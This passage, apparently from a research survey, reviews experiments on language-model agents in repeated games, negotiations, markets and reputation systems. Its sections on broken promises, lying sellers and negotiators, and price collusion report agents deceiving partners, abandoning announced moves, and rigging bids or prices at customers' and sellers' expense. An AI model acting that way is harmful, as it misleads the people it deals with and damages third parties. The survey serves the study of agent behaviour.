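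| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6, the most cooperative model, cooperated in round 1 of every game, then nearly always answered cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. GPT-5 Nano defected whatever its partner did. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 14.3% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22.2% after its partner defected, so a partner could have got more cooperation from it by defecting.

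Affonso describes the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders that play something close to grim trigger, because they cooperated after fewer than 3% of defections, and the Claude models, which did so after 4% to 9%, as more forgiving. These rates can't distinguish grim trigger from tit-for-tat, which also never cooperates straight after a defection. Unlike grim trigger, tit-for-tat cooperates again once its partner has done so, and detecting this requires a test like Akata and colleagues' one-time defector. The difference between the models would also hardly matter in these ten-round games, since a player that forgives each defection with a probability of 4.5% takes 22 rounds on average to do so.

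Gemini 3 Pro returned cooperation less often than Claude Opus 4.6, but much of the gap comes from the last round, in which Gemini always defected. Without that round, its rate would be roughly 87% instead of 77.5%.

### The last round

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in about half of its games in round 9 and in none of them in round 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 also almost completely stopped cooperating in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in the last round of 41 of its 72 games, slightly more than in round 9, so it seems to have treated the last round like any other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also an Anthropic model, cooperated about half as often in round 10 as in round 9.

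Gemini 3 Pro behaved as a strategic cooperator would. Affonso links its play to the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described, and notes that the Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation until round 9 and then about defecting. But a memorised rule about final rounds would lead to the same choices.

The habit seems to extend beyond Affonso's prompts. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), language models wrote whole strategies for a public goods game instead of choosing move by move. Under selfish instructions, Gemini's strategies cooperated far more than the other models' strategies in every round except the last, where they were slightly more likely to defect.

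Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to classify. An unconditional cooperator would also have cooperated with defectors, and a strategic one would have stopped cooperating in round 10. Claude's choices depended on what its partner had done but apparently not on whether the partner could still respond. Affonso suggests that the model may treat cooperation as an end in itself, but adds that it may just not apply backward induction to such decisions. Claude mentions fairness 4.7 times per 1,000 words of its written reasoning, compared with 0.2 times for GPT-5 Nano. This fits the idea that it values cooperation for its own sake, although what a model writes about fairness may not affect its choices.

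The shared history may also matter. A final round has the same payoffs as a single-round game, and Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models mostly defect in single-round dilemmas. Claude's cooperation in round 10 may therefore be a response to a partner that had cooperated in the previous nine rounds, rather than a general willingness to cooperate with anyone.

### Comparisons with people

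Affonso compares these results with two human figures, about 37% cooperation in single-round prisoner's dilemmas and 10% to 20% in the last round of repeated ones. The first comes from Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), which covers 96 studies and more than 3,500 participants. It is an odd benchmark for ten-round games, because Mengel found that cooperation depends mostly on the risk of cooperating alone in single-round games, but mostly on the temptation to defect against a cooperator in repeated games with a fixed end. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) also reports that the details of a repeated game strongly affect how people begin it, although backward induction predicts defection from the first round regardless. There is therefore no single human cooperation rate to compare models with.

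The comparison of last rounds is also uneven. People in these experiments usually play other people, who often defect near the end. Claude Opus 4.6 played fixed strategies, many of which keep cooperating as long as their partner does. It had more reason than a person would to expect cooperation in round 10, so the gap between 57% and 10% to 20% probably overstates how unusual the model is.

Both Claude's and Gemini's ways of ending a game have human counterparts. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 94 people each played 400 games of ten rounds. Most came to cooperate until a certain round and then defect, and they defected earlier as they gained experience. A sizeable minority kept cooperating to the end with partners who did the same. Gemini 3 Pro resembles a person who has settled on defecting in round 10, while Claude Opus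 4.6 resembles the minority. But the models started each game afresh, so they couldn't learn from previous games to defect earlier, as most people did.

People also cooperate more with a lasting partner than with a stranger. In *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022), people played long games with either the same partner throughout or a new, anonymous partner in each round. They cooperated 56.1% of the time with a lasting partner and 28.5% of the time with changing partners. We would expect this difference if people cooperated partly to earn cooperation in return.

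Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with five small open models and mostly found no such drop in cooperation. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in all 100 rounds in both conditions. Google's Gemma 7B fell only from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing ones, and Microsoft's Phi Mini rose from 28% to 50%. These models seem to have ignored whether they would meet the same partner again. The result may not apply to larger models, and it rests on one run of 100 rounds per model and condition. The fixed-partner prompt also told the models that they were human decision-makers with a limited ability to work out the best strategy.

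### Tournaments against classical strategies

A model's overall success depends on the mix of opponents, so researchers since Axelrod have used tournaments. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* reports a tournament that pitted language models against 240 classical strategies. The models did at least as well as the best of these. They usually opened by cooperating, retaliated against defection and forgave some of it, as successful classical strategies tend to do.

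The paper has serious weaknesses. The researchers do not name the models, and they revealed the name of the game in the prompt. They tested how quickly the models and ten human volunteers adjusted when an opponent changed its strategy mid-game. In their results table, the models took 3.7 rounds and the people took 5.4, but in the introduction they describe the models as slower. The models also reportedly earned 4.25 points against fixed strategies while cooperating 81.4% of the time. If that score is per round, it is impossible, because a player can get at most 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so the average at that cooperation rate could not exceed 3.37.

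Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran a more informative set of tournaments, in which successful strategies gained extra copies from one phase to the next. Models from OpenAI and Google competed with ten classical strategies, and Claude 3 Haiku joined for one tournament. The prompt gave the chance that the match would stop after each round, which was 10%, 25% or 75%. With these payoffs, steady cooperation can be worthwhile at 10% and 25% but not at 75%, because the chance of another round (δ) is then only 0.25.

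Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and adapted well to changing conditions. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous against hostile opponents. In one tournament, Gemini eliminated all but one of its rivals, including the OpenAI agent. Claude was the most willing to resume cooperation after a partner exploited it. However, each tournament ran only once, and the winners depended partly on which strategies happened to spread early.

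Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models were reasoning about the game, because nobody could have looked up the best strategy for such a mixed and uncertain population. Many of the nearly 32,000 written explanations they collected discuss how long the match might last and what the opponent was doing. But a model can mention the future without weighing it correctly. In one example, Gemini faced a forgiving version of tit-for-tat that ignores 10% of defections. It defected because it thought a 25% chance of the match ending called for short-term gains. If Gemini had also defected in the previous round, it could have expected to earn another 9.3 points by cooperating from then on, compared with 5.6 by defecting to the end. The mistake is understandable because Gemini didn't know which strategy it faced, but a 25% chance of the match ending was not by itself a good reason to defect.

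In the 2025 tournaments, which used GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash as their more advanced models, OpenAI's models looked trusting and Google's looked ruthless. Affonso's results a year later showed the reverse, with Gemini 3 Flash cooperating nine times as often as GPT-5 Mini.

### Rivalry between teams

Agents that work for a company may deal with colleagues as well as competitors. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tests whether rivalry between groups makes agents cooperate more, as one theory holds for people. Six copies of the same model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas under neutral labels and could leave a match early. In one condition, each agent played all the others for its own score. In another, the agents formed two teams of three and played only the other team's members. In the combined condition, they had teams but played everyone,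 including their teammates.

| Model | No teams | Rival team only | Teams, all opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 Reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Cooperation was highest in the combined condition for Qwen3 and Phi-4, and the increase came mainly from matches between teammates. Tonini and Galke see this as evidence that the theory also applies to language models. A simpler explanation is that the agents followed their instructions, which in the combined condition were to seek the highest score for their group as well as for themselves. Two teammates who cooperate earn their group 6 points, compared with 5 if one exploits the other and 2 if both defect. An agent following this instruction should therefore cooperate with a teammate even if they will never meet again.

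Qwen3 and Phi-4 also cooperated more often in the first round of a match, when the prompt concealed the opponent's identity. This is better evidence of a general effect, but two of an agent's five possible opponents were teammates, so cooperating with an unknown player could still help the group.

Cogito cooperated the most of the three models but had the weakest grasp of the game. After each match, Tonini and Galke asked the agents about the rules, the score and their opponent's behaviour, and Cogito answered worst. The researchers suspect that its cooperation came from a built-in bias or superficial pattern matching. Its cooperation rate alone would have made it look like the best partner.

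### From two choices to negotiation

These games most resemble the part of a business relationship that comes after the parties have agreed on terms. Suppose a supplier and a buyer have fixed a price for ten monthly deliveries, and each month the supplier can cut corners on quality while the buyer can delay payment. A supplier that acted like Gemini 3 Pro might be reliable for nine months and then cheat on the tenth. One that acted like GPT-5 Nano would cut corners from the start, while one that acted like Claude Opus 4.6 would probably deliver properly but respond to a late payment with a poor delivery. Akata and colleagues' result suggests that explaining an honest mistake might help, at least with GPT-4, but agents in games without messages cannot explain one.

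The battle of the sexes is closer to the problem of setting a price, which the prisoner's dilemma does not model. In this game, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. In the version that Akata and colleagues used, agreeing on one option gave GPT-4 10 points and its partner 7, agreeing on the other gave the reverse, and disagreeing gave both nothing. When its partner alternated between the two options, GPT-4 chose its favourite every time. It scored in only half of the ten rounds, for a total of 50 points, whereas taking turns would have earned it 85. Its refusal to alternate also lowered its partner's score. GPT-4 coordinated better when the researchers had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own.

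Affonso found that cooperative models do not demand less in bargaining. This is a more direct test of whether cooperation carries over from one kind of game to another, although it leaves out the most cooperative Claude models. Even a low demand would not necessarily show cooperation. In one of the bargaining games, each player demands a share of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. An agent may demand 40 tokens instead of 60 to leave more for the other player or to reduce its own risk of getting nothing.

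## Games in which agents send messages before they act

If the two players in the battle of the sexes could talk, they might agree to take turns. A supplier that sent a poor batch by mistake could explain the error before its partner retaliated. Conversation helps people in such games. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) cites research in which free conversation reliably raised cooperation. According to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), this happens mainly because people commit to cooperating during a discussion and then keep their word.

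Language model agents might do the same, but their messages might also be deceptive, or polite text that doesn't influence anyone's choices. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by comparing what agents write with what they do next, and by running the same game with and without messages.

### Words and numbers

*When Numbers Start Talking* tests GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Two copies of the same model play the prisoner's dilemma or one of three games with a milder conflict. In the stag hunt, cooperating is best if the partner also cooperates, but risky otherwise. In snowdrift, each player would rather leave the work to the other, but both suffer if neither does it. In harmony, cooperating is always best. The prompt gives each agent a cooperative or selfish personality but doesn't reveal its partner's.

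In each round, the agents send nothing, write a message in English, or exchange lists of ten numbers. In some games the agents choose the numbers as a message, in others they are told to output random numbers, and in the rest a program inserts random numbers to show the effect of a meaningless message. The researchers ran 50 single-round games and 20 ten-round games for each combination of model, game, personalities and type of message.

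In the prisoner's dilemma, words had opposite effects on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3:

| Pair of agents | Round | Cooperation with words | Cooperation without words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, both selfish | Single round | 14% | 0% (no messages) |
| GPT-4o, one cooperative and one selfish | Last of ten | 53% | 19% (numbers) |
| DeepSeek-V3, both selfish | Single round | 33% | 74% (numbers or no messages) |
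| DeepSeek-V3, both selfish | Last of ten | 18% | 96% (numbers) |

The paper attributes the difference to each model's default behavior. Without messages, selfish GPT-4o agents never cooperated, so conversation could only raise their cooperation. DeepSeek-V3 mostly cooperated even when its prompt called it selfish, so conversation could lower its cooperation much more than it could raise it.

This explains which way each model's behaviour could shift, but not why messages in English shifted it. Perhaps an agent writing in English has to argue its character's case, and both agents then read the argument before choosing. In one exchange, a cooperative GPT-4o agent proposed that both cooperate. Its selfish partner replied that it would defect because self-preservation favoured doing so, and then defected. Two DeepSeek agents that write like this might talk themselves out of cooperating, whereas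 a message of ten numbers can hardly convey an argument. In a mixed pair of GPT-4o agents, the cooperative agent argues for cooperation and may sometimes persuade the other.

The experiment can't confirm this, because agents that wrote in English were also told to treat the scenario as a real situation and "be convincing", and those instructions alone might have changed their choices. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats the strategic content of a message and the mere presence of text as separate possible causes. Having the agents chat in English about something unrelated to the game would be a useful control.

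The ten-round games are also weak evidence about reputation. The prompt states that there are ten rounds and that only the last round's penalty will count. A selfish agent therefore does best to defect in round 10, whatever anyone has said, and loses nothing by cooperating in the first nine. DeepSeek's 96% cooperation in the last round can't be strategic. It looks more like a default tendency to cooperate that the word "selfish" was too weak to override.

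The effect was unpredictable in the other two models, and even messages with no content could change behaviour. Two selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 agents cooperated 2% of the time in a single prisoner's dilemma when they exchanged words, and 53% when they exchanged decimal numbers of their own choosing. Two cooperative Mistral Large agents cooperated 95% of the time in most conditions, but only 59% when the program inserted random numbers.

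The agents' own numbers were far from random. In snowdrift, a cooperative GPT-4o agent typically sent ten 3s, the reward for mutual cooperation, and its selfish partner sent ten 5s, the reward for exploiting a cooperator. Across the four models and four games, the receiver's choice in single-round games depended on the numbers in 21 of 60 testable cases, compared with none of 53 for inserted random numbers. But the dependence was just as common when agents were asked only for random output, which suggests that it does not require an intention to communicate. The same numbers could also precede opposite choices. In the stag hunt, the most common exchange was ten 4s answered by ten 3s, after which the cooperative agent cooperated nine times and defected nine times.

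### Broken promises

A more direct test of honesty is whether agents do what they announced. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, the rules of a single-round group game and a list of the moves every player had publicly announced. Each model then chose its real move in private. On average, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

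That figure includes some harmless cases. The researchers covered every possible combination of announcements, including ones that no sensible group would make. In the volunteer's dilemma, for example, everyone suffers a large loss unless at least one player bears a small cost. If all the players have announced that they won't volunteer, a model that breaks its word saves everyone, including itself, from the large loss. But in the public goods game and the diner's dilemma, any broken promise that benefits the agent harms the others. In games with two options, the models took more than 70% of the opportunities to gain by breaking their word.

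Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the models' reasoning in 20,428 cases where they broke a promise. Most of the models usually didn't acknowledge in their reasoning that they were breaking one. The researchers conclude that the models are more like players who maximise their payoff without reflection than deliberate deceivers. If so, an agent's announcement had little influence on its own choice.

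The researchers assigned these announcements, though, so the models had not made the promises themselves. People keep promises they made in a discussion but might feel much less bound by one that somebody else made in their name. The researchers expect models to break their own promises too, and the GPT-5.2 groups in the restaurant game described earlier did so almost every time. The single-round games also gave the agents no reputation to protect, so a strategic cooperator would have broken the same promises whenever doing so benefited it.

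### Giving up a sale to stay credible

In GLEE's repeated persuasion game, the source of the coffee example, the seller has a reputation to protect. A seller that admits a product is bad probably loses the sale, and gains only that the buyer may believe its later recommendations.

How much honesty the seller needs depends on the product. Suppose that a product is good with probability *p*, that a good one is worth *v* to the buyer and a bad one nothing, and that the price is 1. The seller recommends every good product and a fraction *q* of the bad ones. A buyer who follows the recommendations gains *p*(*v* − 1) per round from good products and loses (1 − *p*)*q* from bad ones, so following them pays as long as

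*q* ≤ *p*(*v* − 1)/(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.5 and *v* = 1.25, the limit is 0.25. Over 20 rounds, an honest seller can expect to sell about 10 products, while one that lies about a quarter of its bad products can expect to sell 12.5 without leaving the buyer worse off than if it had bought nothing. At *v* = 2, the limit rises to 1 and the buyer would break even by buying everything, so in theory the seller doesn't need to give up any sales.

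These limits assume that the seller can commit to a policy in advance, which it can't do in the actual game. Shapira and colleagues point out that repetition can partly replace this commitment, because buyers can see the seller's record.

It is hard to say how often language models give up a sale in this game. The benchmark measures the share of good products that buyers bought and the share of bad products that they declined. These measures don't isolate the seller's honesty, because a buyer may decline a bad product either because the seller was honest or because the buyer ignored a lie. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) describes truthful recommendation as typical of the original games, which 13 models from 2024 and early 2025 played, but reports that sellers lied and buyers trusted too little in the live GLEE competition of August 2026. Neither description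 gives a rate for language models, and the competition also included people and fixed programs.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o agents sell to other GPT-4o agents over several rounds, with public ratings. A seller earned $4 on a good product that it described honestly and $6 on a poor one that it advertised as good. On average, 45.8 of 357 purchases per run, or about 13%, were counterfeits, meaning poor products advertised as good. The sellers therefore passed up the more profitable lie in most sales, although the number of counterfeits varied greatly between runs.

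Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with a deposit, so a false claim could lose them money, unlike in cheap talk. A seller that advertised a good product put down 8 dollars and lost it if a buyer successfully challenged the claim, which turned the gain of 6 dollars into a loss of 2. The share of counterfeits fell to about 3%, and both sellers and buyers earned more.

In GLEE, the only penalty for lying is that buyers may stop buying. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) measured this penalty by entering four simple programs in the competition as sellers. The programs recommended every good product and falsely recommended 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the bad ones, with the rate assigned at random for each of 7,391 games. When buyers could safely buy everything, a seller that always lied made 16.1 sales in 20 rounds, compared with 12.3 for an honest one. A seller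 that always lied made about 1.3 fewer sales than an honest one when buyers needed to be careful.

The buyers did learn from the record. Across all these games, they bought from constant liars 78% of the time in the first round, but only 46% by the sixth. They also bought from honest sellers 46% of the time, so on average the liars sold more at first and about as much later. The earlier calculation for an honest seller assumed that a liar loses later sales, but these buyers imposed that penalty only in some configurations, so an agent that lied to them was not necessarily ignoring the future.

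The wording of the recommendations seems to have mattered little. Galat and Rizoiu varied it at random and found that a bare "Yes" or "No" worked as well as their standard message, and that any effect of more persuasive language was slightly negative. Arnold (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, reports a strong correlation between moral language and purchases in 9,337 live messages, after controlling for product quality, round and type of game. But Arnold's agent adapted its wording as it played, and may have used some phrases more often with buyers already inclined to buy. The randomised test is therefore better evidence of how wording affects purchases.

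In the original GLEE games, replacing the seller's yes-or-no recommendation with free text led to worse outcomes when the same buyer stayed throughout and the seller knew how much a good product was worth to that buyer. The share of good products sold fell by 13.6 percentage points, and the share of bad products that buyers declined fell by 12.7 points. Shapira and colleagues suggest that text adds noise to a game in which a seller can earn trust through a consistent record. A buyer can easily check twenty yes-or-no answers against the products that arrived, but a message praising a product may not contain a clear claim to check.

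People outperformed all 13 models as both sellers and buyers. The gap was larger for buyers, which suggests that these older models were worse at judging sellers than at selling.

### Lying and believing lies

Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in one-time negotiations between strangers, where agents have no reputation to protect. Each model played both buyer and seller. In some games, one agent knew both sides' price limits, while the other knew only its own limit and a range containing its partner's.

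The informed agents were consistently misleading, averaging between 1.0 and 1.3 on the honesty scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In one game, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that could accept as little as $1.29 proposed $1.95 as a fair price. The uninformed agents scored between 2.3 and 2.7 for credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them.

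The informed agents got less than half of the surplus, although game theory predicts that they will get most of it. When only the Sonnet 4.6 seller knew both limits, the buyer got 70% of the surplus. When only the buyer knew them, the seller got 68%. The other four models showed the same pattern, though it was weaker in some cases.

The offers help explain this. In about two thirds of the games, the uninformed agent began by asking for more than its partner could possibly accept, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew both limits. It had to make concessions but still finished ahead. The informed agents made more moderate opening offers and conceded more, perhaps because they knew a deal was possible and settled for one.

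The misleading messages therefore didn't bring the informed agents a good price. When the researchers removed the messages from GPT-5.2's games, informed sellers did better, and the buyers' advantage fell by about half. Informed buyers did about as well as before. An agent that misleads its partner without gaining from it may be imitating how people haggle. We can't be sure, because removing the messages silenced both sides, and the informed agents might have done even worse if they had been candid.

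Deception became more useful after training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit, without rewarding it for lying. It got better prices, but its honesty score fell by 0.35 when it was the buyer and by up to 0.72 when it was the seller. The trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared when it couldn't send messages.

An agent that hears from the same sources repeatedly can protect itself by remembering which ones were wrong. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and nobody warns the agent. Because the reports overlap, a lie eventually contradicts an honest report. As the scout lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell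 to 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. At least one recent model can therefore identify an unreliable partner from its record without being told to look for one, an ability that honest sellers need their buyers to have.

### Signalling with a low bid

Agents can also communicate through their moves. In a bidding game run by Yao and colleagues, two agents based on Gemini Pro compete for shares of a network's capacity. Each agent pays its bid and gets a share equal to its share of the total bids. The whole capacity is worth 2 to each agent. If both bid 0.5, each gets half the capacity, worth 1, and keeps 0.5 after paying. Neither can do better by changing its bid alone. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but keeps 0.9.

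In one game, the first agent cut its bid to 0.1 as a signal, while the second went down only to 0.2. The first agent got a third of the capacity and a payoff of 0.57. Against another bid of 0.2, it could have earned about 0.94 in the next round by raising its bid to 0.43. Instead, it stayed at 0.1, reasoning that 0.57 was still more than the 0.50 it had earned before and that the other agent would probably match its bid after seeing it.

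The agent gave up about 0.37 for the chance of a better relationship, which is the kind of restraint a strategic cooperator would show. But as mentioned earlier, the prompt for this game contained advice to signal. The agent was told that both agents would gain if they lowered their bids together, and was even advised to hold the signal for one round because the opponent wouldn't have seen it yet.

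When the prompt left out this advice and asked the agents only to maximise their total payoff over several rounds, they changed their moves slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. So the experiment shows that Gemini Pro can carry out a signalling strategy and give sensible reasons for it, but not that it would come up with one unprompted.

The low bids also hurt the seller of the capacity, whose loss the agents' payoffs don't include. The seller receives 1.0 when both agents bid 0.5, but only 0.2 when both bid 0.1. The two bidders together gain the 0.8 that the seller loses, which we would call bid rigging in a real auction.

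### Cooperation at the buyers' expense

Anthropic found that reasoning alike can hurt copies of the same model, even though it might seem to help them cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, its agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their total rewards. Anthropic presents this as an example of conformity. Identical agents are likely to make the same mistake together, whereas a group of different people would probably include some who kept cooperating. Anthropic gives no figures and doesn't say in which round the agents defected, so we can't tell whether they were reasoning back from a known last round.

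In a pricing game, between three and eight agents sold the same product, which each bought wholesale for 10, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. Customers in such a game buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down towards 10. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

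The sellers face the same choice as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that four sellers agree to charge 15 and share 100 customers equally. Each earns 125 per round. A seller that charges 14.90 instead gets all 100 customers and earns 490, but the others may then cut their prices to 10 and leave it with nothing in later rounds. If *n* sellers share the profit and one can take nearly all of it once, keeping to the agreement pays when

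δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

This gives a threshold of 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. Larger groups should find it harder to keep prices up, because each seller gets a smaller share of the profit and has more to gain by undercutting.

Removing the private channel didn't stop the agents from coordinating. They matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but equal prices alone don't prove it, since sellers would also charge the same price if competition had pushed them all down to cost. Price levels would make the evidence stronger, but Anthropic doesn't report them for this condition. Still, the result suggests that a marketplace can't rely on blocking private messages to keep its sellers competing, because public prices can serve as signals.

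In the example with four sellers, customers pay 500 more per round under the price agreement than they would at cost. A researcher who scored only the sellers' choices would miss this and call the agreement a success, because each seller gives up the immediate gain from undercutting, keeps its word and protects a valuable relationship. Patience and care for reputation can benefit customers when a coffee seller is honest, but they can also help a cartel keep prices high.

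When sellers restrict their sales, buyers can lose more than the sellers gain. In the market game run by Yao and colleagues, two agents began by selling 5 units each. One then cut its sales to 4 while the other stayed at 5, and by round 5 both were selling 3.75. The agents also retaliated against breaches of this arrangement. When the researchers made one agent sell 5.625 units, the other raised its sales to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first had compensated by selling only 2.5.

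In this game, the profit on each unit is 15 minus the total number sold, so each agent's profit rose from 25 to about 28.1 per round. If that margin reflects what buyers are willing to pay above cost, as in a textbook market, the buyers' gain from trading is half the square of the total quantity, and it fell from 50 to 28.1. By cooperating, the two sellers together gained 6.25 per round, while their buyers lost 21.9.

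## Games in which an agent's record follows it to new partners

Suppose the coffee seller now meets a different buyer every Monday. A buyer who gets a poor batch can't retaliate, because the two will never trade again. The seller loses future sales only if later buyers find out what it did and avoid it. Game theorists use the term indirect reciprocity for treating a partner according to how it has treated others.

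Researchers use changing partners to isolate the effect of reputation. An agent that plays ten rounds with the same partner may cooperate because that partner could retaliate. If an agent never meets the same partner twice, later partners can reward its good conduct only if they see its record, so an experimenter can remove the record and see whether cooperation disappears.

### When helping a stranger pays

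Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analyse a simple game of this kind. In each round, a donor can pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. Donors then become recipients and the reverse, everyone moves on to a new partner, and no pair meets twice. Suppose that all the players help only those who have never refused to help. A donor that gives pays *c* now and receives *b* in the next round. If δ is the weight it puts on the next round, giving pays when δ*b* ≥ *c*, or

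δ ≥ *c*/*b*.

If the donor gives up 1 and the recipient gains 2, the threshold is 1/2. Without a public record, the next donor can't know whether a player gave, so a selfish player never gives. A selfish player also never gives if everyone knows which round is the last, by the same backward induction as before. Even with a perfect record and a high δ, nobody gains by being the only one to give, so universal refusal remains an equilibrium.

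In theory, the amount of information in the record also matters. Suppose Bo never helps anyone, and Ann therefore refuses to help Bo. If the record shows only that Ann refused, the next donor will assume that she, like Bo, never helps anyone. Ann would do better to help Bo and keep her record clean, but then nobody punishes Bo. If the record also shows whom Ann refused and what that player had done before, the next donor can tell that she was punishing Bo. Fuller records should therefore help strategic players cooperate.

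### Strategies passed on over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early test with language models. Twelve copies of one model each started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, a donor chose how much to give up, and the recipient got twice that amount. No agent met a former partner, and the agents didn't know how many rounds there would be. The donor saw what share of the recipient's resources the recipient had last given away, and to whom. It also saw what that player had given the time before, and so on for up to three steps.

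Before the first game, each agent wrote itself a strategy. After the games, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations and ran the experiment five times with each model.

Agents end with 10 units each if nobody gives, and with an average of 30,720 if every donor gives everything. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents reached averages of several thousand units in the best runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash groups reached a few hundred at most, and GPT-4o groups never exceeded a few dozen. In each model's best run, the average donation rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o.

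Cooperation among Claude agents grew in three of the five runs. In those three, the first generation gave 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a group must start above some threshold for cooperation to grow. Five runs are too few to establish this, but it fits the theory, since giving is worthwhile only if enough others reward it.

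The written strategies show how that reward could grow. One first-generation Claude agent gave the average of the three donations it could see. Suppose a donor with 50 units raises its donation from 50% to 60%, giving up 5 more units. If its next partner also has 50 units and follows this rule, the partner gives 1.7 more units, which are doubled to 3.3 before the donor receives them, leaving the donor with a net loss. A tenth-generation Claude agent gave 76% of the weight to the recipient's own last donation. Under that rule, the donor would get back 7.6 units for the same 5. If most of the group used such rules, a selfish agent would benefit from giving more.

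Other parts of the same strategy are harder to explain by self-interest. It called for larger donations in the final 14% of rounds, when a strategic cooperator would cut them. The rule never took effect, because the agents didn't know when the game would end.

When donors could also punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of theirs, Claude groups did better still, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. The threat alone may have caused the improvement, or the improvement may have been chance, since results still varied widely across Claude runs. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

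### Ratings, gossip and dropped partners

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents RepuNet, a reputation system for groups of agents in which the agents keep the record themselves. After each encounter, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1. It also rates itself, based on how it thinks others see it. If it is pleased or displeased enough, it gossips about the partner to another agent, which may revise its own rating of that partner. Finally, each agent decides whether to keep the other as a possible future partner. The model makes every judgement in response to a prompt, and no formula controls any of the steps.

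Ren and colleagues tested groups of 20 GPT-4o mini agents, telling some to care about the group and others to look after themselves. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an inconvenient energy-saving programme, or invested money with a partner who could break an agreement about sharing the proceeds. The table gives the share of cooperative choices in the last five rounds.

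| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Ratings but no gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no ratings | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

With the full system, cooperative agents formed tight clusters and cut off those with low ratings. The effect is large, but it doesn't isolate the role of reputation among strangers, because agents could meet the same partners again and drop the ones that had cheated them. Their own experience was often enough, which would explain why cooperation fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points without gossip, the only way an agent could learn about someone it had never met. Gossip also gave agents little warning about bad partners, since about 90% of it was positive in the energy-saving game.

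The self-ratings may themselves have affected cooperation, since describing how others see it gives an agent a strong hint that its image matters. An agent with no ratings lacks both the information and the hint, so the comparison doesn't show which one raised cooperation.

### Six models in four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues compared fixed partners, reputation records and other arrangements in the same experiment. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and the small open model Qwen3-30B. They prompted each agent to maximise its own total points and gave the actions neutral labels. In repeated games, another round followed with 80% probability, and agents saw the last three rounds.

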